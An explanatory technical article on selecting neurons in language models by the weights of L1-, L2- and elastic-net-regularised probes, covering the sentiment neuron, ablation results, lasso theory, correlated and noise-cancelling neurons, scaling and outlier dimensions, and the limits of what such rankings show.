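# Selecting neurons with L1- and L2-regularised probes, and how far the rankings can be trusted

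## What a probe-based neuron ranking is and what it claims

A probe-based neuron ranking orders the units of a neural network by how much weight a simple classifier, called a probe, gives to each. Researchers train the probe to predict some property of a text (the tense of a verb, the sentiment of a review, whether an answer is false) from the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. They leave the network unchanged. The ranking helps them narrow thousands of units, or hundreds of thousands in a large language model, down to a few that they can examine one at a time.

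### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known unit from this kind of work by accident. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they tested whether a network trained only to predict text would also learn to represent sentiment. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in a corpus of over 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. The network processed one byte at a time and carried forward a state of 4,096 numbers, which it updated at every byte.

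After training, the researchers ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the 4,096 numbers at the end of each review, and fitted a linear classifier to predict "positive" or "negative" from them. They used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the classifier's absolute weights and drives many weights to exactly zero. They chose it because it gave better accuracy than the more usual L2 penalty when they had very few labelled examples, not because they were looking for neurons. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the fitted classifier used "surprisingly few of the learned units", and when the researchers looked at which units contributed, one stood out.

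Radford and colleagues tested that unit on IMDB film reviews. Its final values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They inferred from the 0.58-point gap that the unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

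They also tested whether the unit could control the text the network generates. The network predicts the next byte, so it can generate text one byte at a time, and the researchers held the unit at +1 or −1 throughout. The network produced praise at +1 and mostly complaints at −1, with some positive sentences among them (one sample opens "Great little item"). The researchers suspected that these appeared because the training corpus held over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They presented a table of samples but did not count how often the control worked, and they did not hold other units fixed for comparison.

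### Neurons, probes and rankings

The numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output are its activations, and they come in vectors. A neuron, in this literature, is one coordinate of such a vector. In the Amazon network that means one of the 4,096 coordinates of the recurrent state. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the word can mean two different things. Each layer passes on a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), the hidden state h. Inside the layer, a feedforward block, also called an MLP, expands h into a longer vector a and then adds a result back to h. Leaving out normalisation and the layer's attention step, the plainest version is

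a = σ(W₁h + c₁), followed by h_new = h + W₂a + c₂,

where the matrices W and the offsets c come from training and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Some researchers count the coordinates of a as the neurons and others the coordinates of h.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied feedforward neurons, measured just after σ. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) studied hidden-state dimensions, and its main model, multilingual BERT, has 768 of them in each layer. By contrast, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used every feedforward neuron of a fairly small model as input to one probe, for a total of 348,160 inputs.

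The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds everything up, and turns the total into a probability:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

P(the text has the property) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A weight of 2 means that one extra unit of activation multiplies the odds of the property by e², about 7.4, if all other activations stay the same. A weight of zero means that the neuron has no effect on the probe's prediction. Fitting the probe means finding the weights and the offset b that maximise the log-probability of the correct labels minus a penalty for large weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. The elastic net uses both penalties.

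Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, set out the whole procedure in the form that most later work follows. They used it to find neurons for parts of speech and similar properties in translation and language models. It has four steps:

1. Run labelled text through the trained model and record the activations beside the labels.
2. Fit a penalised probe that predicts the label from the activations.
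3. Sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. The sign drops out because a neuron that falls when the property is present is as informative as one that rises.
4. Keep the top of the list. The cut-off can be a fixed number of neurons, every neuron with a non-zero weight, or (as Dalvi and colleagues had it) enough neurons to make up a chosen share of the total weight.

A ranking is a permutation of the d neurons, and the selected set of size k is its first k entries. In the ideal ranking, as Antverg and Belinkov describe it, the first k neurons hold more information about the property than any other k neurons do, for every k. Such a ranking may not exist, since the best pair of neurons may not contain the best single neuron. Finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search over hundreds of neurons. Sorting by weight avoids that search,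 but the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee a ranking close to the ideal.

### Taking the sentiment neuron away

If one neuron held almost all of the sentiment information, a classifier without it should do badly. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They took the released weights of the Amazon network, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, and retrained the classifier on the remaining inputs. They did this on four collections of reviews: sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon customer reviews and full-length IMDB reviews. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

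| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

The largest loss from deleting the neuron is 0.66 points. (The IMDB figures differ slightly from the 2017 ones because the two papers split the reviews differently.) On the Stanford sentences, accuracy rose by a tenth of a point. Donnelly and Roegiest read this as a sign that the neuron can lower accuracy, but so small a change is weak evidence for that. The bottom row also shows that the single neuron comes closest to the full set on IMDB, the dataset behind the original 0.58-point gap. On the other three datasets it trails the full set by three points or more.

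They then removed neurons one at a time on the Stanford sentences, starting with the largest weight. Accuracy fell to that of the sentiment neuron alone only when about a hundred neurons were left, all from the bottom of the ranking. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most beat the sentiment neuron. Because each classifier had a hundred inputs, the sentiment neuron is still remarkable as a single predictor, although a few others came close when tested alone. But the random draws refute the idea that little sentiment information lies elsewhere.

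Something similar happens in far larger networks. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) studies false statements by language models on medical questions. It ranks neurons by how well each one separates the labels by itself, without using probe weights. In this study, the choice of neurons matters mainly for sets smaller than about 50, and once sets reach about 300 neurons, random ones do as well as selected ones.

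### Three claims in one

Calling a unit "the sentiment neuron" implies that it predicts sentiment, that the network encodes sentiment in that unit in particular, and that the network uses the unit when generating text. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and a probe's weights provide direct evidence only for the first.

The claim about prediction is also the easiest to establish. The researcher trains a probe on only the selected neurons, measures its accuracy on held-out examples, and compares this with a baseline, such as the accuracy of a probe trained on an equal number of random neurons. The sentiment neuron does well on this test. But high accuracy depends partly on the probe. Antverg and Belinkov found cases in which one type of probe, using neurons from a random or even a deliberately reversed ranking, was more accurate than another type using its own highest-ranked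 neurons.

It is also unclear exactly what the neurons predict. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on all final-state neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The accuracy of a classifier on the average state over the whole sentence went from 88.03% to 89.13%. The final state therefore depends heavily on the last words of a short text, and what a classifier reads from it may not be the sentiment of the whole text. Their test used the full vector, so it is only indirect evidence about the single neuron, though Radford and colleagues had themselves described that neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

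The claim about particular neurons needs much more evidence. If two neurons always have the same activation, a probe predicts equally well from either, so if one gets a larger weight, that is not because of any difference in their activations. To show that the selected neurons are the ones that encode the property, a researcher has to show that a probe trained on other examples or with another penalty selects them again, and that the remaining neurons cannot predict the property as well. The sentiment neuron fails the second of these tests badly. It does better on the first in a loose sense, since Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the Amazon network from scratch and again found a single strongly predictive neuron, this time with its sign reversed. Even that result depends on how the text is summarised, because more neurons had large weights when average activations were used instead of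 final ones.

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the neurons. This means changing them while the model runs and checking that the output changes in the property at issue, that little else changes, and that the effect is larger than when other neurons are changed in the same way. The deletion experiment removed an input from the classifier and left the language model untouched, so it was not an intervention in this sense. Its result is compatible with a network that relies on this one unit for sentiment every time it generates text, while copies of the information go unused elsewhere. Antverg and Belinkov stress that a property can also be readable from some neurons even though later layers don't use it there.

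The experiment that fixed the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 is the best evidence that the neuron is more than a good predictor, because it intervened on the neuron. It shows that setting the neuron's value can make the network's text more positive or more negative. It doesn't show whether the network depends on the neuron when its value isn't fixed. Testing that would require disabling the neuron and measuring what the network can no longer do.

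### From one unit to large language models

Researchers have changed the penalty several times and the type of neuron once. They used L1 first, for the accidental reason above. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because L1 alone tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group, and they wanted the whole group. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used an L2 penalty to find units in a recurrent network that tracked how deeply a word sits in its sentence's grammatical structure. Because they didn't trust the weights of correlated units, they checked the selection by switching the units off. They found the number units in the title without a probe, by switching units off one by one. From 2023 the work moved to the feedforward neurons of large language models. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models of up to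 6.9 billion parameters. They treated the size of an L1 probe's weights as one of several existing scores for selecting neurons, and added selection methods of their own. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, returned to plain L1 and reported that fewer than one feedforward neuron in a thousand is enough to predict when a model will make up an answer. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) fits an elastic net to 20 random resamples of the data and keeps only the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. Cavus and colleagues repeated the L1 procedure of *H-Neurons* on two models and judged detection, localisation and causal control separately. They found support for detection and for a small causal effect, but none for the claim that only the selected neurons would have worked.

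## What L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties do to the weights

Two researchers who fit probes to the same activations can get different rankings simply because they chose different penalties. Write n for the number of labelled examples, d for the number of neurons, and pᵢ for the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The three penalised losses are:

L1 (lasso): −Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

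L2 (ridge): −Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Elastic net: −Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Fitting the probe minimises the loss. The first term is the same in all three losses and is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the loss penalises large weights. Some software averages the first term over the n examples instead of summing it, which makes the same λ n times as strong. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compare neuron rankings based on these losses.

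If the property has more than two labels (noun, verb, adjective and so on), the probe needs a separate weight vector for each one. Dalvi and colleagues fitted these vectors together and ranked the neurons separately for each label.

The worked examples in this section replace the first term with squared loss, ½E(error²), which is half the average squared difference between the probe's score and a numerical target. Squared loss gives short formulas for the best weights.

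### Why L1 gives exact zeros and L2 does not

Suppose we move a neuron's weight from zero to a tiny value ε. The fit improves by about |g|ε, where g is the slope of the loss at zero, without the penalty. The L1 penalty goes up by λε. Both changes are proportional to ε, so if |g| is smaller than λ, the penalty goes up by more than the fit improves, and the best weight is exactly zero. The L2 penalty goes up by only λε², which is smaller than |g|ε once ε is small enough. L2 therefore gives a neuron a weight of exactly zero only if g is exactly zero, which almost never happens on real data.

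For a logistic probe, the size of g has a simple meaning. It is the absolute value of

Σᵢ (yᵢ − qᵢ) xᵢⱼ,

where yᵢ is 1 if example i has the property and 0 if not, qᵢ is the probe's current probability for the property, and xᵢⱼ is neuron j's activation. The bracket is the error that the probe still makes on example i. A neuron gets a non-zero L1 weight only if its activations line up closely enough with the errors that remain after the other neurons have done their part. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give the squared-loss version of this condition: the slope equals λ in size for every neuron with a non-zero weight, and is at most λ for all the others.

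When neurons are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the squared-loss solution has a separate formula for each neuron's weight. Let c be a neuron's weight with no penalty. The L2 penalty changes it to c/(1+2λ). The L1 penalty moves it towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. The elastic net moves c towards zero by λ₁ in the same way, then divides the result by 1+2λ₂. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) derives these formulas with a slightly different convention for λ. At λ = 0.2, three neurons with unpenalised weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 get 0.57, 0.21 and 0.07 under L2, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0 under L1.

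In this setting, neither penalty can rank a weaker neuron above a stronger one, so both lists have the same order, though L1 can drop the weakest neurons from its list. If different penalties produce contradictory rankings under squared loss, the cause must be correlation between the neurons or differences in their scales.

### Neuron axes and rotations

A probe's weights form a vector in activation space, where each neuron is an axis. The L2 penalty is λ times the squared length of that vector. Rotating the space changes the vector's coordinates but not its length, so the penalty doesn't depend on which axes we use. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that if we rotate all the activations by a matrix M and refit an L2-regularised logistic regression probe, the new weights are the old ones rotated by M, and every prediction stays the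 same.

The L1 penalty depends on the weight vector's direction relative to the axes. For a vector of length 1, the penalty is λ if the vector points along a single axis. If the vector spreads equally over k axes, each weight has magnitude 1/√k and the penalty is λ√k. In the 768-dimensional hidden state of multilingual BERT, the penalty for a direction spread equally over all the coordinates would be nearly 28 times the penalty for a direction along one of them, even if both separated the labels equally well.

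An L1 probe tends to return a short list of neurons because its penalty favours solutions that use few of them, so a short list is only weak evidence that the network stores the property in a few neurons. An L2 probe with weights concentrated on the same few neurons would be stronger evidence, because the L2 penalty does not favour directions aligned with individual neurons.

The preference for axes does help when it happens to be right. Ng asked how many training examples a classifier needs when only a few of its inputs matter. For L1 logistic regression with the penalty strength chosen on held-out examples, he proved that a number growing with the logarithm of d is enough to come close to the best predictor that uses only a few inputs. Going from 1,000 inputs to the 348,160 in the study by Cavus and colleagues less than doubles the logarithm. (The bound also depends on the number of relevant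 inputs, the size of their weights and the accuracy wanted, and Ng gives only the general form of that dependence.)

For L2 he proved a lower bound that covers any learning method unaffected by rotation of the inputs. For every such method there is a problem in which a simple threshold on one input decides the label, yet the method still needs a number of examples proportional to d. A rotation-invariant learner would do equally well if the label depended on a slanted direction instead of an axis, so it can't use the fact that the answer lies on an axis and has to search the whole d-dimensional space.

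In simulations, Ng trained L1- and L2-regularised classifiers on 100 examples, with one relevant input and a growing number of irrelevant ones. The L2 classifier's error rose quickly towards 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the L1 classifier's error stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs. L1 also did better than L2 when three inputs were relevant, when each input was half as relevant as the one before, and when there were 200 examples.

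These results strongly favour L1, but only for prediction. The lower bound is for a worst case, which a property encoded jointly by many neurons may not resemble. The upper bound guarantees that the L1 probe's loss will be low, but it doesn't determine which neurons get the weight, as a small example shows.

### Five copies of one signal

Let x and z be independent signals, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be x + 0.3z. The network has six neurons, of which five equal x and one equals z. Most people would say the x neurons matter more, since x makes up most of the target.

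Under the L2 penalty, all five copies get the same weight w. If z gets the weight v, the loss is

½(1 − 5w)² + ½(0.3 − v)² + λ(5w² + v²).

Setting the slopes to zero gives

w = 1/(5(1 + 0.4λ)) and v = 0.3/(1 + 2λ).

Changing λ can reverse the ranking even when the network stays the same. At λ = 0.1, each copy has a weight of 0.192 and z has 0.25, so z ranks first despite being the weaker signal. At λ = 1, each copy has 0.143 and z has 0.10, so the copies rank first. The weights are equal at λ ≈ 0.36.

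The five copies split the weight on x, so each looks less important than it would alone. Splitting also reduces the penalty on a total weight of T from λT² on one neuron to λT²/5 when it is spread evenly over five. The weight on z therefore shrinks faster than the weight on the copies as λ increases. The x neurons would rank first at every λ if there were three copies or fewer, but four copies are enough for z to rank first when λ is small.

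Under the L1 penalty, the copies' weights sum to 1 − λ, and every split without negative weights gives the same loss. The weight on z is 0.3 − λ until λ reaches 0.3, and zero after that. At λ = 0.1, the copies' weights sum to 0.9 and z has a weight of 0.2. Then z ranks second if one copy has the full 0.9, first if the copies have 0.18 each, and fifth if four copies have 0.225 each. All three sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the ranking a researcher sees depends on the fitting software.

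The elastic net gives each copy the weight (1 − λ₁)/(5 + 2λ₂) and gives z the weight (0.3 − λ₁)/(1 + 2λ₂), or zero if λ₁ is 0.3 or more. This determines how the copies divide their total weight, but each still gets only a fifth of it.

| Penalty | Each copy of x | z | First in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, λ = 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.250 | z |
| L2, λ = 1 | 0.143 | 0.100 | the copies |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | any split of 0.9 | 0.200 | depends on the split |
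| L1, λ = 0.3 | any split of 0.7 | 0 | one or more copies |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.167 | the copies, narrowly |

Real neurons are rarely exact copies of each other, but strong correlations are common. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected with an L1 probe, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron. When the correlation is imperfect, the L1 loss usually has a single best solution, but being unique doesn't make that solution meaningful. Zou and Hastie point out that the gap between two neurons' L1 weights need not shrink to zero even as their correlation approaches 1, so a tiny difference between two nearly identical neurons can decide which one is selected.

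Fan and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that L1 suits properties learned by a few focused neurons and L2 suits properties that a group learns jointly. The example suggests caution in inferring how many neurons carry a property from how many an L1 probe selects. Five neurons carry x here, but an L1 probe may well select only one of them, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network has a single x neuron.

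### A neuron that only cancels noise

A neuron can get a non-zero weight even if it carries no part of the target, unlike the neurons in the examples so far. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised this problem for brain recordings, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of the brain areas involved in a task. Their simplest example also applies directly to neurons.

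Suppose neuron 1 is s + e, where s is the signal that separates the labels and e is noise, and neuron 2 is only the same noise e. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 leaves s, so the best weights are (1, −1), and a ranking by absolute weight places the two neurons equally. Neuron 2 gets its weight because it cancels the noise in neuron 1, even though it carries no information about the label on its own.

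Penalties do little about this. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise variance 4, then under squared loss with λ = 0.1 the L2 weights are about (0.72, −0.68) and the L1 weights (0.80, −0.775). Both penalties break the tie, but the useless neuron remains a very close second. L1 sets the useless neuron's weight to zero only when λ reaches 0.44, and by then the weight on neuron 1 has fallen to 0.11.

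An uninformative neuron can even rank first. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first of two measurements has an average that differs between the classes, but the noise in the two is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. In their sample, the correlation with the label was 0.83 for the first measurement, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination. The classifier needs the large weight on the second measurement to predict accurately.

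The same paper includes a larger simulation, with 64 measurement channels laid out on a grid. A signal was present in two corners and a strong distractor in two corners, one of which they shared. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, fitted logistic classifiers, and correlated the weights with the true pattern of the signal over the channels. The correlation was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2, using penalty strengths chosen by cross-validation. All the classifiers put large weights on the corner that held only the distractor, and did so consistently across datasets, so repeating the fit on new data would not have exposed the error.

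A mean-difference score avoids this problem because it is calculated for one neuron at a time, so cancelling another neuron's noise doesn't raise a neuron's score. The score is the neuron's average activation on examples with the property minus its average on examples without it. For neuron 1, this is the full difference in s. For neuron 2, it is zero, apart from chance differences in a finite sample, because the noise has the same average in both groups.

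The simulation supports this. Haufe and colleagues scored each channel by its covariance with the label, and these scores had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. When the label has two values, a neuron's covariance with the label equals its mean difference times a factor that is the same for all neurons, so the two scores give the same ranking.

The weights can also be corrected after fitting. Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying a linear classifier's weight vector by the covariance matrix of its inputs gives, up to a constant, the covariance of each input with the classifier's score. In the two-neuron example, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly excludes neuron 2. But if the classifier's score still contains noise, the neurons that carry the noise will show up in the result.

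Claiming that neurons predict a property calls for a different ranking from claiming that they encode it, so the mean difference is not better for every purpose. With the variances above, neuron 1 alone accounts for a fifth of the variance of s, while the two neurons together account for all of it. Neuron 2 therefore belongs in a small set chosen to predict the label well, but not in a set meant to contain the neurons that carry the signal. The mean difference has the opposite weakness in the example with five copies, where it ranks all five copies of x above z, although the last four add nothing to a set that already has the first.

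L1 doesn't establish the second claim, because a sparse list of neurons doesn't show that the property is localised. A penalty on the weights is an assumption about how best to read the signal out, not about where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues explain that a classifier with few non-zero weights may be reading a signal present in many inputs, as with the five copies. A classifier with many non-zero weights may be reading a signal present in only one input and using the others to cancel noise.

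### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians have worked out when these penalties treat correlated variables sensibly, mostly for squared loss. Ng's theorems are about classification, and his L1 result is for logistic loss. The results of Zou and Hastie, and of Zhao and Yu, are for squared loss, so they are only a guide for the usual logistic probe, except where a simpler argument carries over.

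Zou and Hastie's main result is the grouping effect. If two neurons are identical, any strictly convex penalty gives them equal weights, and both L2 and the elastic net (with λ₂ above zero) are strictly convex. Unequal weights can't be optimal because replacing them with their average leaves every prediction unchanged and lowers the sum of squares. This argument also holds for logistic loss, because it uses only the predictions and the penalty. Under L1, averaging leaves the penalty unchanged, so the five copies could divide their weight in any way.

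For neurons that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie prove a bound. The inputs must have equal variance and the two weights the same sign. The difference between the two elastic-net weights, divided by the sum of the absolute target values, is then at most

(1/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the neurons. The square root is 0.77 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.14 at 0.99, so the bound becomes useful only for neurons that are close to being copies. It also weakens as λ₂ gets smaller. A researcher who adds a very small L2 term to an L1 penalty gets a unique answer for exact copies but little assurance about anything else.

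Zou and Hastie note that when there are more neurons than examples, the lasso selects at most n variables, where n is the number of examples. Suppose more than n neurons have non-zero weights. With only n examples, their activations must be linearly dependent, so one can shift weight among them without changing any prediction on the training data. Small shifts change the L1 penalty at a constant rate, which must be zero at the best solution, so one can keep shifting without changing the penalty until some neuron's weight reaches zero. Repeating this brings the number of non-zero weights down to n. The argument again depends only on the predictions, so a logistic L1 probe also has a best solution with at most n non-zero weights.

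The elastic net does not have this limit and can keep every neuron, because its L2 term has the same effect as adding d artificial examples to the data, one for each neuron, which brings the total to n + d.

In a large model, this limit is a small fraction of the neurons. Cavus and colleagues had 348,160 inputs and started from 2,000 questions per dataset, so an L1 probe trained on one dataset needs non-zero weights for at most 0.6% of the neurons, whatever the network is like. This limit alone could produce a finding that "fewer than 1% of neurons" encode a property. The sets that Cavus and colleagues selected had ten neurons or fewer, far below the limit, so the strength of the penalty rather than the number of examples determined their size.

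Zhao and Yu assume that the target is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus noise, and ask when L1-penalised regression (the lasso) will find exactly those variables, with the correct signs, as the number of examples grows. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition. To check it for an irrelevant neuron, one predicts that neuron from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, flips the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight, and adds up the coefficients. The condition holds if the absolute value of this sum is below 1 for every irrelevant neuron.

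If the totals stay clearly below 1, a suitable λ recovers the right set with probability approaching 1. When the number of variables is fixed and any total exceeds 1, no λ recovers it reliably, however much data there is.

In their three-variable example, x₁ and x₂ are relevant, and x₃ is irrelevant but correlated with both: x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓(noise). When the target is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, the total for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, and the condition fails. With 1,000 examples, the lasso selected x₃ first as the penalty was relaxed and never dropped it. One unit of weight on x₃ supplies ⅔ of x₁ and ⅔ of x₂, which would otherwise take 4/3 units of weight, so using x₃ lowers the L1 penalty. When the target is −2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0. Using x₃ then no longer lowers the penalty, and the lasso can correctly set its weight to zero.

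Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds whenever all correlations are safely below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant variables. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant neurons and about 0.05 for ten. The condition can also hold with larger correlations if their structure is favourable, so a correlation of 0.7 rules out this guarantee when two or more neurons are relevant, but it doesn't prove that L1 has chosen wrongly. Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, likewise warn that highly correlated variables can easily violate the condition.

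Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices and counted how many met the condition. With one variable in eight relevant, the condition held for all matrices with 8 variables, 68.6% of those with 64, and 19.5% of those with 256. With half of the variables relevant, it held for 33.8% of matrices with 8 variables and none with 64 or more. Activations don't have random correlation matrices, and a network with a few cleanly separated neurons might meet the condition more often. But even one layer of a language model has far more than 256 neurons, and the condition held less often as the number of variables grew.

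These theorems also need careful reading because "relevant" means having a non-zero weight in the best linear formula for the target. In the noise-cancelling example, that formula is s = neuron 1 − neuron 2, so a method that recovers the relevant variables perfectly will select both neurons, including the one that carries no information about the label on its own. Even if every condition in the theory held, the method would only identify neurons that are useful for prediction.

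### Scale

A neuron's weight also depends on the units of its activation. If we multiply a neuron's activations by 10 and divide its weight by 10, every prediction stays the same. Without a penalty, then, rescaling a neuron's activations can move it up or down the ranking. With a penalty, rescaling also affects the fit, because a neuron with larger activations needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution and so incurs a smaller penalty.

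The z neuron from the earlier example shows both effects. Suppose its activations are multiplied by a scale factor c, so they are cz instead of z. With squared loss, its L2 weight is 0.3c/(c² + 2λ). Its L1 weight is (0.3c − λ)/c², or zero if λ is at least 0.3c. The table gives the values at λ = 0.1. The contribution is the weight times c, which is the coefficient of z in the probe's score.

| Scale c | L2 weight | L2 contribution | L1 weight | L1 contribution |
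|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.299 | 0.029 | 0.290 |

Each copy of x has an L2 weight of 0.192 at this λ, so the z neuron ranks first under L2 at its original scale and last at the other two, although it carries the same information at all three. Under L1, a larger scale makes a neuron easier to select but puts it near the bottom of the ranking among the selected neurons. At c = 10, the neuron keeps a non-zero weight until λ reaches 3, whereas the unscaled neuron drops out at λ = 0.3.

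The usual remedy is to standardise the neurons before fitting by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zou and Hastie do this before defining the elastic net. Multiplying each weight by the neuron's standard deviation after fitting is a weaker fix. It turns the weights into contributions, but the fit has already penalised the neurons unequally, and in the table the L2 contribution of the same signal still ranges from 0.014 to 0.299.

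Standardising treats each axis separately, so an L2 probe on standardised activations is no longer rotation-invariant. Rotating the activations before standardising them gives a different probe. Ng makes a similar exception in his list of rotation-invariant methods. He includes methods that first reduce the data to its principal components, but only if the inputs have not been rescaled to equal variance.

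Mean-difference scores also depend on scale, since multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its score by 10. Dividing the score by the neuron's standard deviation removes this dependence but reintroduces some of the noise. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, correlation with the label, which includes this division, matched the true pattern at 0.87, clearly worse than covariance. The drop came from the corner where the signal and the distractor overlapped. The signal was as strong there as in the other corner, but the distractor made the channels vary more, and dividing by that larger variation lowered their scores. Standardising therefore changes the ranking from how much neurons change with a property, in the network's own units, to how large that change is relative to their overall variation.

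## Choosing the units, the labels and the examples

Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons encode past tense in English verbs. Before fitting a probe, she has to decide which of the model's activations to use, which words to label and what to compare them with. Each choice can change which neurons rank highest, even if the penalty stays the same.

### Feedforward neurons or hidden-state dimensions

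The axes of the hidden state are largely arbitrary. In the plain layer described earlier, W₁ reads the hidden state h and W₂ writes back to it. If we rotate h by a matrix M, we can cancel the effect by replacing W₁ with W₁M⁻¹ and W₂ with MW₂. With the same adjustment everywhere else the model reads or writes h, and similar ones to the offsets and normalisation, the model's output does not change. But each new dimension is a mixture of the old ones, so a past-tense ranking of the old dimensions is useless for the new ones.

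Feedforward neurons can't be rotated in this way, because σ acts on each coordinate separately, and rotating before σ gives a different result from rotating after it. Gurnee and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. They think a recognisable feature is more likely to line up with one of these axes than with an axis of the hidden state. They measure activations just after σ because the model then combines those values linearly through W₂, as a linear probe does.

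Gurnee and colleagues tested this with compound words such as "social security", looking for single neurons that separate the compound from phrases containing only one of its words. For comparison, they multiplied the activations by random matrices, which turned every axis into a mixture of neurons. The best 50 neurons predicted the compounds better than the best 50 mixtures did. This is decent evidence that the neuron axes are meaningful, although they call the task easy.

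The hidden state's axes are not completely arbitrary either. Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate, so training can treat some axes differently from others. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that traces very large hidden-state values partly to such algorithms. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained with a different algorithm and lacked the usual extreme values. This is a reason to expect a few dimensions with very large values, but not to expect one that encodes past tense.

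### Outlier dimensions

These huge dimensions are a practical problem for anyone ranking hidden-state dimensions. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that dimension 557 had the smallest value in 96.6% of the 3.68 million vectors they took from BERT. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension accounts for about 9% of the total variance on average, and 1% to 17% in individual models.

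A mean-difference ranking can be wrong by chance alone. Suppose a dataset has 200 past-tense verbs and 200 other examples. One dimension has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.5 higher on the past-tense verbs. An outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and no connection with tense. The difference between the outlier's two averages has a standard error of 10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1, so it ranks above the tense dimension about six times in ten. If both dimensions are standardised first, the outlier's chance difference is typically about 0.1, and the tense dimension almost always ranks higher.

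Luo and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute value of weight times activation instead of by weight alone, because a neuron with a large weight contributes little if its activation is close to zero. When they probed BERT for a word's position in the sentence, the outlier came first in every layer. But this measure is also high for neurons whose activations are large and hardly vary. A dimension that always stays near −10, with a weight of 0.5, adds about −5 to the probe's output for every word, whatever its tense. The offset b could add the same constant, but their probe had no offset, so the outlier may have ranked high partly because it filled that role. Their better evidence for a link between outliers and position is that the outliers disappeared when they trained a RoBERTa model without position information. For tense, weight times standard deviation is safer because it counts only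 variation in the activation.

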